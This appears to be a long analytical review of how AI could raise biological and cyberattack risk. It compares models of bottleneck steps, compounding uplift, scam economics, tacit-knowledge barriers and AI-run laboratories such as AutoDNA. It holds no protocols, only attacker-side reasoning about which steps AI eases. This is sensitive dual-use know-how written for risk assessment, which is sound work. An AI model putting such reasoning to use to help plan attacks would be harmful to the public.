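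How much reassurance this history offers depends on what counts as success. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, raised this problem in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a collection of reviews of the book. He complained that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never says when a program has succeeded. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans wrote that it might have killed tens of thousands of people had the wind blown toward the city. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. A weapon that is too unreliable for an army might still be good enough for someone who only wants to kill many people. The leak doesn't show that a small group could do the same, because the Soviet Union had resources that no terrorist group can match, but it does show that a program that fails to build a military weapon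 can still be dangerous.

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute asked biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience why bioterrorist attacks are so rare. Since the 1980s, only one has killed anyone, the anthrax letters of 2001. The professionals said this is partly because biological weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. Attackers can't control when or where a virus spreads, and vaccinating their own side would give them away. People who want to cause harm usually find a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack cheaper and more predictable. According to Olvera, AI helps plan these other attacks too, so it doesn't yet give anyone much more reason to choose biology.

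This argument concerns the number of attempts, which a test of laboratory skill can't measure. Even if the argument is right, AI could still increase harm overall, since making every weapon easier to use could lead to more attacks of other kinds. The argument applies least to the rare person who wants a pandemic because no one could control it.

In the second essay, *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera returns to the difficulty of the work. Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody, because they had made serious mistakes at several stages. Correcting one of those mistakes would probably have made no difference, but an adviser who caught all of them might have made a great difference. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how close AI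 is to being that adviser.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies of language models. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with web access alone and found no statistically significant benefit, and neither did a similar RAND study with 45 participants. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without publishing full details. Peppin and colleagues stressed that gathering information is only an early stage, and that attackers would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They found no study that measured how better access to information affected the later stages, and called for analysis of the whole chain.

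The lack of a study doesn't show that the later stages would stop anyone, and small trials can easily miss a real effect. The results also go out of date quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching a "high risk" level for biology, though the review had relied partly on the company's earlier, more reassuring results.

The claim about the physical stages has held up better. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report a study in which beginners using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as beginners with only the internet. They also conclude from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers, although they cite the opposing view, from another analysis, that those barriers are overstated.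 So AI has made the early stages much easier since the first trials, as critics of the review feared, but there is still evidence that a later stage holds people back.

### Whether the barrier is the right one

The main objection is that this view holds only if analysts have correctly identified the limiting step and AI can't ease it. Specialists disagree even on the first point. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey, of RAND, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and more if industry is included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network, estimated 40 to 70 in universities. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice unauthorized work at night.

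If Montague is right, AI that helped with everything except that step and access would add few capable people. If Sharkey is right, thousands of people could already carry out an attack, so the main reason they haven't must be that hardly any of them want to. AI could still raise the risk by making many more people capable. Suppose one person in a million wanted to attack, regardless of skill. The expected number of would-be attackers would be 0.01 among 10,000 capable people and 10 among 10 million.

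People who hold this view mostly accept that its conclusions are provisional. The Golden Gate Institute for AI expects a large effect once several capabilities together cover all the rate-limiting steps. It lists other exceptions, such as AI that makes each attack more likely to succeed without increasing the number of attacks, or that gives advanced abilities to people who don't fear retaliation. Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the possibility that AI increases biological risk "would be irresponsible."

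Olvera writes of laboratory work that "none of these difficulties is permanent," and even her most skeptical interviewees thought that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. But she argues that this hasn't happened yet. Automated laboratories still need experts to set them up for each new procedure, and an attacker who paid a company to do one part of the work would still have to do the rest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley likewise wants assessors to observe what scientists can do with AI in real laboratories before drawing conclusions from what AI might do in theory.

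These replies make the view easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. If attackers need AI's help with five steps, the number of attacks may barely change as AI becomes able to help with the first four, then rise sharply when it can help with the fifth. A long period without an increase in attacks would therefore be weak evidence about what happens next. Assessors would have to monitor the limiting step and keep checking that it was still the limiting one.

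Some arguments for the view also rely on arithmetic that doesn't support it. The blogger eurydicelives, in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, points out that making a biological weapon takes many steps, several of which fail more than 10% of the time. Multiplying the chances of success at each step, and the chance of avoiding detection throughout, gives a very low overall chance. This is a good reason to think an attack is unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't show that AI's help makes little difference. In the probability model, raising the chance of success at any step raises the overall chance by the same ratio, however low it is.

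## The view that easing one step multiplies the value of the others

People who expect AI's help to compound think easing one step often raises overall risk by more than the improvement in that step, because attackers would also change what they do at the other steps. Attackers could spend the time they save on harder work, give AI several steps in a row, pick different victims or try more often, and other people might join them. Most of the theory comes from economists who study companies, so applying it to attackers is an inference.

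### Kremer's O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather made its O-ring seals malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the accident as the emblem of any work in which one mistake can ruin the product. For a process with *n* tasks, the model is

expected output = *k*ᵅ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *n* × *B*.

Each *q* measures a worker's skill at one task as the average share of the product's full value that survives the task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise. The firm's capital is *k*, α determines how much extra capital adds, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Only the result of multiplying the *q*s together matters for the comparison with attacks.

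Improving one step of an attack is worth more when the other steps are more likely to succeed. Suppose a successful attack would bring a gang $1 million, and each of its four steps works half the time. A specialist could raise the last step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. If the other steps stay at 0.5, the specialist adds 5 percentage points to the attack's chance of success, worth $50,000 to the gang. If AI has raised the other three steps to 0.9, the same specialist adds 29 points, worth about $292,000. The specialist multiplies the chance of success by 1.8 in both cases, but a gang that could not afford the fee before might now pay it, in which case AI would have led to an improvement at a step it cannot do.

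Kremer draws the same conclusion about firms. Firms with skilled workers in most jobs bid the most for skilled workers in the remaining jobs, so skilled workers end up at the same firms. The model also assumes that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

Reliability also makes longer processes worth attempting. If every step works 90% of the time, a process can have at most six steps and still succeed more than half the time, but at 99% it can have up to 68. Kremer uses this kind of reasoning to explain why more skilled workers use more complex technologies. Attackers who become more reliable might likewise attempt plans that used to be too likely to fail.

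When tasks are done in sequence, a mistake wastes more work the later it happens. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and if their work was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A mistake at that point would have wasted everyone's work. An attacker who fails at the last step likewise wastes the effort spent on all the earlier ones, so AI saves the attacker more effort by making a late step more reliable than by making an early step more reliable by the same amount.

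This compounding matters little when one of the other steps almost never works and nobody can improve it. If the last step succeeds once in a thousand tries and there is no specialist to hire, raising the success rate of each of the other three from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the whole plan almost six times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success is still only about 1 in 1,400. The gang would have little reason to invest in the rest of the plan.

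### Saved time goes to the harder steps

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker's limited time to Kremer's model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans calls this the "focus mechanism" and gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can think harder about strategy.

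*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economics of AI, explains the calculation. A worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. A machine then takes over *k* tasks and does them at a fixed quality θ, leaving the worker to divide the same hours among *n* − *k* tasks. If the worker used to do each task at quality *q*, then

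output after ÷ output before = (θ/*q*)ᵏ × (*n*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In a hypothetical case, one person has 40 weeks to prepare an attack with four steps. They spend ten weeks on each step, and each has a 50% chance of working, so the attack succeeds 1 time in 16. AI then takes over one step and does it as well as the person did. The person now has 13.3 weeks for each of the other three steps, whose chances rise to 67%, and the attack succeeds about 1 time in 7. The overall chance has more than doubled, but a test that compared success rates only at the step AI took over would find no uplift. Even if AI succeeded at that step only 25% of the time, the attack would be slightly more likely to succeed than without AI.

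The result assumes that the AI is good enough, which in this example means succeeding at least 21% of the time, and that extra time improves the remaining steps. Someone who fails because a supplier refuses to sell to them, or because they lack a machine, gains little from three more weeks. The mechanism probably matters most for a person working alone. In a large gang with a separate specialist for each step, AI that replaces the email writer does not give the money launderer any more time.

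Gans and Goldfarb also criticize indexes that score a job by averaging how well machines can do each of its tasks. They argue that such averages are misleading when the tasks depend on one another, and that what matters is where the bottlenecks are and how people reallocate their time around them. The same objection would apply to a risk assessment that averaged AI's scores across the steps of an attack.

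### Runs of neighboring steps

Demirer and colleagues describe a different source of compounding, which arises when AI does several steps in a row. In their model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone, or can give it to AI and check the result. The firm can also give AI a run of neighboring steps, which the economists call a chain, and have a person check only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is therefore

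time to request and check the last step ÷ product of AI's success rates at every step in the chain.

One of their examples has three steps that would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and requesting and checking one attempt takes a person 25, 3.5 and 4 units. If the firm considers each step separately, it gives AI only the third, and the work takes 35.4 units of human time. If it gives AI all three and checks only the end result, the work takes 15.6. AI then does the middle step, despite failing at it 70% of the time, because repeating the chain takes so little human time. Someone who tested the middle step alone would correctly find that it takes less human time without AI, and might wrongly conclude that nobody would give it to AI.

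The order of the steps matters too. In another example from the paper, a firm has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI, and people spend 28 units of time. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, the firm chains them and people spend about 24.2. The steps are the same in both cases, so counting how many AI can do would not reveal the difference.

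Chaining can also delay the gains from better AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with one easy step and one hard one, which together would take people 14 units of time. They measure AI's quality by its success rate at the easy step. Below 50%, the firm uses no AI. Between 50% and about 92%, it gives AI only the easy step, and the total time falls slowly to about 10.3. Above 92%, it chains the two steps, and the total falls to 4 as AI approaches perfection. The last roughly 8 percentage points of improvement therefore save more time than the previous 42.

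*Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why gains come late. People get better at a task by doing related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks a machine could do, in order to stay good at the tasks it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a linked group then adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

Demirer and colleagues tested their model by comparing two sets of data with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. One set covers American occupations, with each occupation's tasks in an order that a language model suggested. The other covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, with the processes in an order that practitioners had recorded. The tasks people gave to AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance, though the runs averaged only 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. After the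 economists allowed for differences between occupations or between types of task, people were four to six percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for a neighboring one.

The evidence that scattered steps hold back AI use is mixed. In the business processes, people used AI for a smaller share of steps when the steps AI could do were more spread out. In the occupations, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The economists suspect that the language model's guesses about task order were too rough to reveal it. They stress that all these results are associations and don't show causation.

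The study does not cover crime. In its model, a firm loses only the time it takes to check the output when a run fails, but failure can have worse consequences for an attacker. The three-step chain above works about one time in four. A fraudster could keep retrying something like it in private, for example to prepare a set of forged documents, but not if each failure alerted the victim. The attacker also has to be able to tell whether the final output is right, which may take expertise. A physical step in the middle of a pathway splits the chain in two, so the attacker also has to check the work done before that step.

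### Why scam emails are so implausible

AI can also make it worthwhile to redesign an attack from the beginning. Many fraudsters send emails about a fortune in Nigeria that almost nobody believes. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explained that this saves labor. Sending email costs almost nothing, but a person then has to correspond with everyone who replies, and replies from people who will never pay (false positives) waste the fraudster's time. An absurd story puts off most of these people and leaves the few who might believe it.

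Suppose a fraudster can send either a far-fetched email or a believable one to the same list of people, and each victim pays $1,000:

| | Far-fetched email | Believable email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 50 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 20 |
| Total payments | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $40 | $8,000 | −$20,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $1 | $9,950 | $19,000 |

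When conversations cost $40 each, only the far-fetched email makes money. If AI reduces the cost to $1, the believable email earns almost twice as much as the far-fetched one, so the fraudster switches and the number of victims doubles. If the fraudster had kept the far-fetched email, AI would have saved $1,950 and produced no more victims. Switching is worthwhile only when a conversation costs less than about $10.50. Above that price, cheaper conversations raise the fraudster's profit without changing the number of victims.

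Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in 2023 that fraudsters no longer need to put people off, since a language model can keep writing to them at almost no cost. Automated conversation could also bring new groups of victims within reach. Herley found that as victims become rarer in a population, a fraudster can profitably attack a much smaller share of them, because each success comes with more false positives. Automation weakens that protection by making each false positive less expensive.

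The argument assumes that far-fetched emails act as a filter. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The familiar story may be what beginners send because they lack the means to send anything better, while a few fraudsters with other stories make most of the money. If so, easier conversation might still help the beginners, but nobody would be giving up a filter.

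Redesign also fails if another step is the bottleneck. A fraudster who can collect only ten payments without the bank reversing them gains nothing from finding twenty victims instead of ten. The language model also has to be persuasive enough to keep the extra victims who answer the believable email interested until they pay.

### More attackers, more attempts and weaker newcomers

A better chance of success can make more people willing to try. Suppose a theft brings in $20,000 and works 5% of the time. An attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so someone who cares only about money will try if it costs them less than that. If AI doubles the success rate, people whose costs are between $1,000 and $2,000 will try as well. The number of successful thefts then more than doubles, because more people try and each attempt is twice as likely to work. This effect is weak when potential attackers stay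 away for reasons other than money, such as fear of prison.

Existing attackers may also try more often. Someone with 100 hours to spare can make two 50-hour attempts. If each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. If AI halves the work, they can make four attempts, and the chance rises to 34%. As with retrying a single step, this holds only if a failure doesn't prevent further attempts and the attempts are independent. For example, someone who misunderstands a procedure will probably get it wrong all four times.

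Whether AI enables new people to carry out attacks depends on which step it makes easier. Gans describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes who can do a job. If a machine takes over the most demanding part, more people can do what remains, but if it takes over the routine part, the remaining work is more specialized and fewer people qualify. By the same reasoning, AI that does an attack's hardest step could enable many newcomers to carry it out, while AI that handles only the paperwork would mostly help people who were already capable.

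The newcomers may succeed much less often than existing attackers, as in Anterola and colleagues' cyber model. Suppose 100 people can complete a difficult first step, and 30% of them go on to complete the attack. AI then gets 400 more people past the first step, but only 3% of those complete the attack. Five times as many people now reach the second step, but successful attacks rise only from 30 to 42. An analyst who applied the old 30% rate to everyone would have predicted 150.

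How much worse the newcomers do depends on whether people who are bad at one step tend to be bad at the others too. A skilled chemist who can't write software may do very well once AI writes it, but a beginner who can do neither will probably get stuck on the chemistry. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* shows that the way workers sort themselves into firms can change how strongly their skills at two tasks are correlated, so the result of an experiment may depend on who takes part. A trial with university students could give the wrong answer about criminals. If people learn the later steps partly by doing the earlier ones, as *Workflows and Automation* assumes about related tasks at work, newcomers who let AI do the first step will also be less prepared for the second.

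But weak newcomers become more dangerous if AI keeps improving. Suppose it later raises everyone's chance of completing the remaining steps to 50%. With only the original 100 people, successful attacks would have risen from 30 to 50. With the 400 newcomers, they rise from 42 to 250, an increase more than ten times as large. The first improvement added only 12 attacks by itself, but it made many more people able to benefit from the second.

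### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the organization SaferAI, used nine cyberattack models to try to estimate how gains in numbers and quality would combine. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the team used past incidents and published statistics to estimate what four factors would be without AI: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They estimated the chance of success by dividing each attack into the stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what hackers do.

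They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team considered AI that matched the best results available in October 2025 and AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. To show how uncertain the total was, the team used a computer to repeatedly draw random values from the ranges the experts considered plausible and multiply them.

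The nine human experts made these estimates only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

With AI from October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down, and small declines in several factors multiplied into a large overall decline. Part of this decline was probably a side effect of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out some of the very high values, which lowered the averages.

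To find out what drove the changes, the team divided the credit among the four factors in proportion to the logarithm of each one's gain. If the number of attackers doubled and the success rate quadrupled, for example, the success rate would get two-thirds of the credit. All four factors contributed, and none dominated across the scenarios. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected attackers who tried more often to attract the police or run out of infrastructure. That suggests more retries may add less than simple arithmetic implies.

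AI's effect on the number of attackers was also uneven. AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies with ransomware but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. For infrastructure sabotage, however, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, especially once AI could do every benchmark task.

The models give stronger evidence that AI may help with many parts of an attack than that the gains multiply, because the team built the multiplication into them. They also leave out defenders' responses, so they can't show a thermostatic effect reducing the gains. Finally, each scenario uses a single success rate for all its attackers. If AI brings in less capable newcomers, the total will be too high unless the experts lowered that rate to account for them.

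Other features could make the totals too low. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. AI has also improved a lot since October 2025, so the estimates for AI that can do every benchmark task may now be more relevant. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the models to compare risks and decide which to deal with first.

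## The view that the remaining barriers are weaker than they look

Both views so far largely take for granted that the steps AI doesn't help with are hard. A third group of analysts accepts that those steps stop most would-be attackers today but doubts that they will continue to, or that they were ever as hard as people assumed. These analysts argue that attackers can sometimes avoid a hard step, that beginners can learn some supposedly hard skills quickly, and that automation is reducing manual work to giving the right instructions. Most of this argument concerns biology, where the hardest steps are physical.

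### Stages with more than one route

An assessor may call a stage hard after considering only one way of doing it. If attackers could switch to another method, a single low probability for the stage understates the risk. Anterola and colleagues therefore apply the OR formula to two of their biological stages.

The size of the error depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose an assessor gives a stage a 5% chance of success after considering only one route. If three other independent routes also work 5% of the time, and the attacker can try them all, the true figure is about 19%. If the other three each work only 0.1% of the time, it is 5.3%. A long list of theoretical alternatives is therefore little evidence of a large error until somebody has estimated how well each would work.

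If a barrier was always weaker than the assessor believed, today's risk is higher than estimated, with or without AI, but the most that AI could multiply it by is lower. This limit, called the stage's headroom, is 20 when attackers pass the stage 5% of the time and only about 5 when they pass it 19% of the time.

The alternatives also help some attackers less than others, because a beginner who has learned a single procedure can't switch as easily as a well-funded team of experts. AI might narrow that gap by helping the beginner start on a second procedure, though no study that Anterola and colleagues cite measures this.

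### What "tacit knowledge" covers

Tacit knowledge is the barrier people mention most in debates about biological weapons, and it is central to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programs. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, and they and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

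They start from an existing division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill. Communal tacit knowledge exists in the way a group works together. These distinctions explain why know-how is hard to pass on, but a risk assessor needs to know how long a skill takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it at all. Jia and colleagues therefore arrange the skills by difficulty:

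| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Basic handling tasks with clear signs of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Workflow execution | Following a protocol in order, on time and without missing steps | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Protocol optimization | Adjusting for equipment, scale, organism or local conditions | Months to years |
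| Troubleshooting novel failures | Diagnosing problems that no document covers | Years |

They agree that expert judgment is a real barrier for beginners, who would need years of practice and access to mentors to develop it. But they claim that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They write that some expert judgment "may be difficult to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome."

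Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are within reach. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home. Jia and colleagues add that training materials are easy to find and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

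This is good evidence that many people learn basic laboratory work, though most of them had teachers and working equipment. It doesn't show that the simplest harmful path requires only basic laboratory skills, which is the claim that matters for risk. A full public defense of that claim would come close to describing the path, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust.

Other people with laboratory experience disagree. Olvera, whose essay draws on interviews with practitioners, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship. She says delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and on memory of how things should look and feel, which current AI training methods don't capture. The two sides differ little on the simplest techniques, since Jia and colleagues also think that supervision shortens the learning from weeks to days.

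They disagree more sharply about protocol optimization, which means adapting a protocol to local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards it as unavoidable. SecureBio estimates that this skill takes months to years to learn, so if every harmful path requires it, people with only basic skills can't complete any of them. If many protocols tolerate error, as Jia and colleagues believe, small local differences may not matter much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example of the Soviet anthrax factory doesn't settle this, because the factory had to meet military standards.

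Even if SecureBio's essay is right, AI's effect may not be large. If beginners can already learn the basic skills in weeks from public material, a chatbot that teaches them adds little. The essay is stronger evidence that inexperience is a poor safeguard than that AI provides high uplift. Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect on these barriers to a later post.

AI can probably add more where know-how is hard to find but possible to put into words. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for human experts. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer. If a model can answer a question in writing, the knowledge required is at most weakly tacit. The score therefore suggests that AI can supply a good deal of weakly tacit knowledge,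 but it doesn't measure whether a person could then do the work by hand.

### When machines do the handwork

Anterola and colleagues expect that design software, laboratory automation and automated DNA synthesis may turn some physical barriers into informational ones, which AI can address more easily. If a robot does the work, the person needs correct instructions instead of manual skill.

The most advanced example so far is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which its builders described in *Nature* on November 4, 2026. In earlier automated laboratories, experts configured the instruments and fixed the workflow in advance, and AI helped with separate tasks such as searching the literature or analyzing data. 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (China Science Daily) that the Shanghai team described in plain language what each instrument can do and gave all the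 instruments a common code interface, so that an AI model can work out which one to use and how to operate it.

A user types a request in ordinary language. Several AI agents then divide up the work of searching the literature, choosing reagents, designing the procedure, and writing and running code for the machines. They analyze the results and revise the plan if necessary. A separate control system checks the programs, keeps track of the instruments and schedules jobs.

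InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026), a summary of *Nature*'s news coverage, reports that the AI system running a Chinese laboratory can work with more than 20 kinds of equipment. In one trial, it confirmed a cancer-related mutation that a clinical test had already found. In another, it wrote a short sentence into DNA, stored the DNA and read the sentence back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations.

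People still did a lot of the work. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, they built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no cells or animals. The *Nature* paper doesn't establish that a novice could do dangerous work with the system, and it doesn't measure how much help a novice would get.

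AutoDNA nevertheless weakens Olvera's argument that automated laboratories need experts to set them up for each new procedure. Its agents now do that setup for procedures within its instruments' range. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) also addresses this problem, describing a system that translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, a job that had been slow.

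Turner notes that human experts support AutoDNA even when the person requesting an experiment has no expertise. The expertise is still needed, but the laboratory supplies it. An outsider would therefore need access to a laboratory like this one, which is also a barrier. In an invented example, an amateur has a 50% chance of getting the judgment in some stage right and a 10% chance of getting the handwork right, for an overall chance of 5%. A robot that did the handwork perfectly would raise this to 50%. But if only 10% of amateurs could get a harmful request past the laboratory's operators, the chance would fall back to 5%.

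An access barrier can fail for many attackers at once, because one laboratory with lax checks could serve everyone who found it, whereas each attacker has to learn manual skills separately. But operators can strengthen an access barrier by tightening their checks when they learn of a danger, while nobody can make a manual technique harder to learn.

It is uncertain whether such checks will be in place. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which catches mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine, but not a well-written program for a harmful experiment. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou calls for laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, told *Nature* that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human approval for some steps and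 a way to monitor and pause experiments.

Biology may also be harder to automate than the demonstrations suggest. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a "reality gap" in which samples are contaminated or mixed up, conditions drift, and experiments fail without visible signs. An experienced scientist might suspect a problem, but a novice who depended on the system might not. Agents would have to notice such problems in raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks to test this ability, because tests built on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

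Sequitur Research ran a more ambitious test, which OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in November. Turner (2026) quotes that description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The testers asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design a two-part check of its initial findings, a project that would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance after the start.

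The exercise covers far more of the work than a set of written questions, but it assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility that can support the model. It therefore tests whether AI could run such a laboratory, but not whether an attacker could get access to one. A simulation also includes only the failures its designers thought of. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for concerning uplift, so even a high score would be hard to interpret.

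### Signs that a barrier is eroding

Anterola and colleagues argue that, in biology, help with planning changes little as long as the physical stages almost always fail. This reassurance depends on three of their six stages (acquisition, formulation and delivery) remaining physical or tacit. They list work that they think is already weakening those barriers, including software that plans gene-editing experiments for non-experts and a system that uses smart glasses and robots to assist people at the laboratory bench. They also cite a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey that disputes whether tacit knowledge is much of a barrier.

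None of these projects completed a whole harm pathway, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that the barriers hold now but are eroding faster than a fixed model implies, so the reassurance is "a monitored, time-limited assumption." It does seem time-limited, but the claim about speed has less support, because their examples show new abilities without measuring how often anyone gets through the three stages.

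One objection to this view is that nobody can refute the claim that a barrier "may erode." If nothing happens for ten years, its proponents can say that the erosion is still under way. To make the claim a forecast, they would have to give a date, or at least say what they expect to see first.

Anterola and colleagues would watch for a sustained rise in estimated success rates at the three hard stages (acquisition, formulation and delivery), though they give no dates. They expect better design tools, laboratory automation run by AI agents, and wider access to remote laboratories or automated DNA synthesis to drive the rise. They also sketch a formal trigger for companies to act. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a simulation like the one in Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models would combine the estimates. Companies would have to act if at least a tenth of the simulated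 results showed AI multiplying the chance of success by more than a preset figure, such as two, and the gain came mainly from the three hard stages.

The trigger can't be used yet because nobody has collected the estimates for those stages. Anterola and colleagues review no tests specific to delivery, and they have no record of comparable attacks to check the estimates against. For now, the assumption has a time limit but is hardly monitored.

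SecureBio's learning times are easier to test because they concern the present. If untrained volunteers working alone could not carry out a basic harmless protocol after several months, the table would be wrong about the easy skills. There is no similarly safe way to test the claim that those skills are enough for a dangerous outcome.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology comes close to defining complete conversion. One way for a model to reach it is to carry out the full cycle of engineering or synthesis without human intervention. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues noted that OpenAI had not yet turned this into a published test. The November system card has a section on evaluations for the Critical level, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 one level lower, at High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, read the results as small net progress on the Critical tests and a slight decline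 on the High ones. He thought the model probably hadn't reached Critical, but he wasn't confident. SecureBio also found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biological capability. Knowledge scores like SecureBio's are a poor guide to conversion because they could level off while laboratory automation kept improving.

The work people still do in AutoDNA suggests a better forecast. Someone who thinks manual barriers are falling quickly could predict that by the end of 2028, an untrained user will be able to order a harmless experiment on living cells that lasts several weeks from a laboratory where people only restock supplies. If that didn't happen, the view would be less plausible. Researchers could also track progress each year by measuring how often people have to intervene in a run and how many results they have to interpret themselves. These earlier signs matter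 because laboratories need time to set up screening before untrained users can succeed.

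## Biology: do gains at early steps reach the end?

If AI helps beginners with the early steps of a laboratory project but a later step is the bottleneck, they should get further than before but finish no more often. If gains multiply, they should also finish more often. Of two relevant studies from February 2026, one gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer, and the other had beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Both supplied AI models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series, so the difference in their results is not due to one study using newer models.

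### Large gains at the computer

The 4.16 figure in Chan and colleagues' review comes from the computer-based study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Its eight sets of problems ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI.

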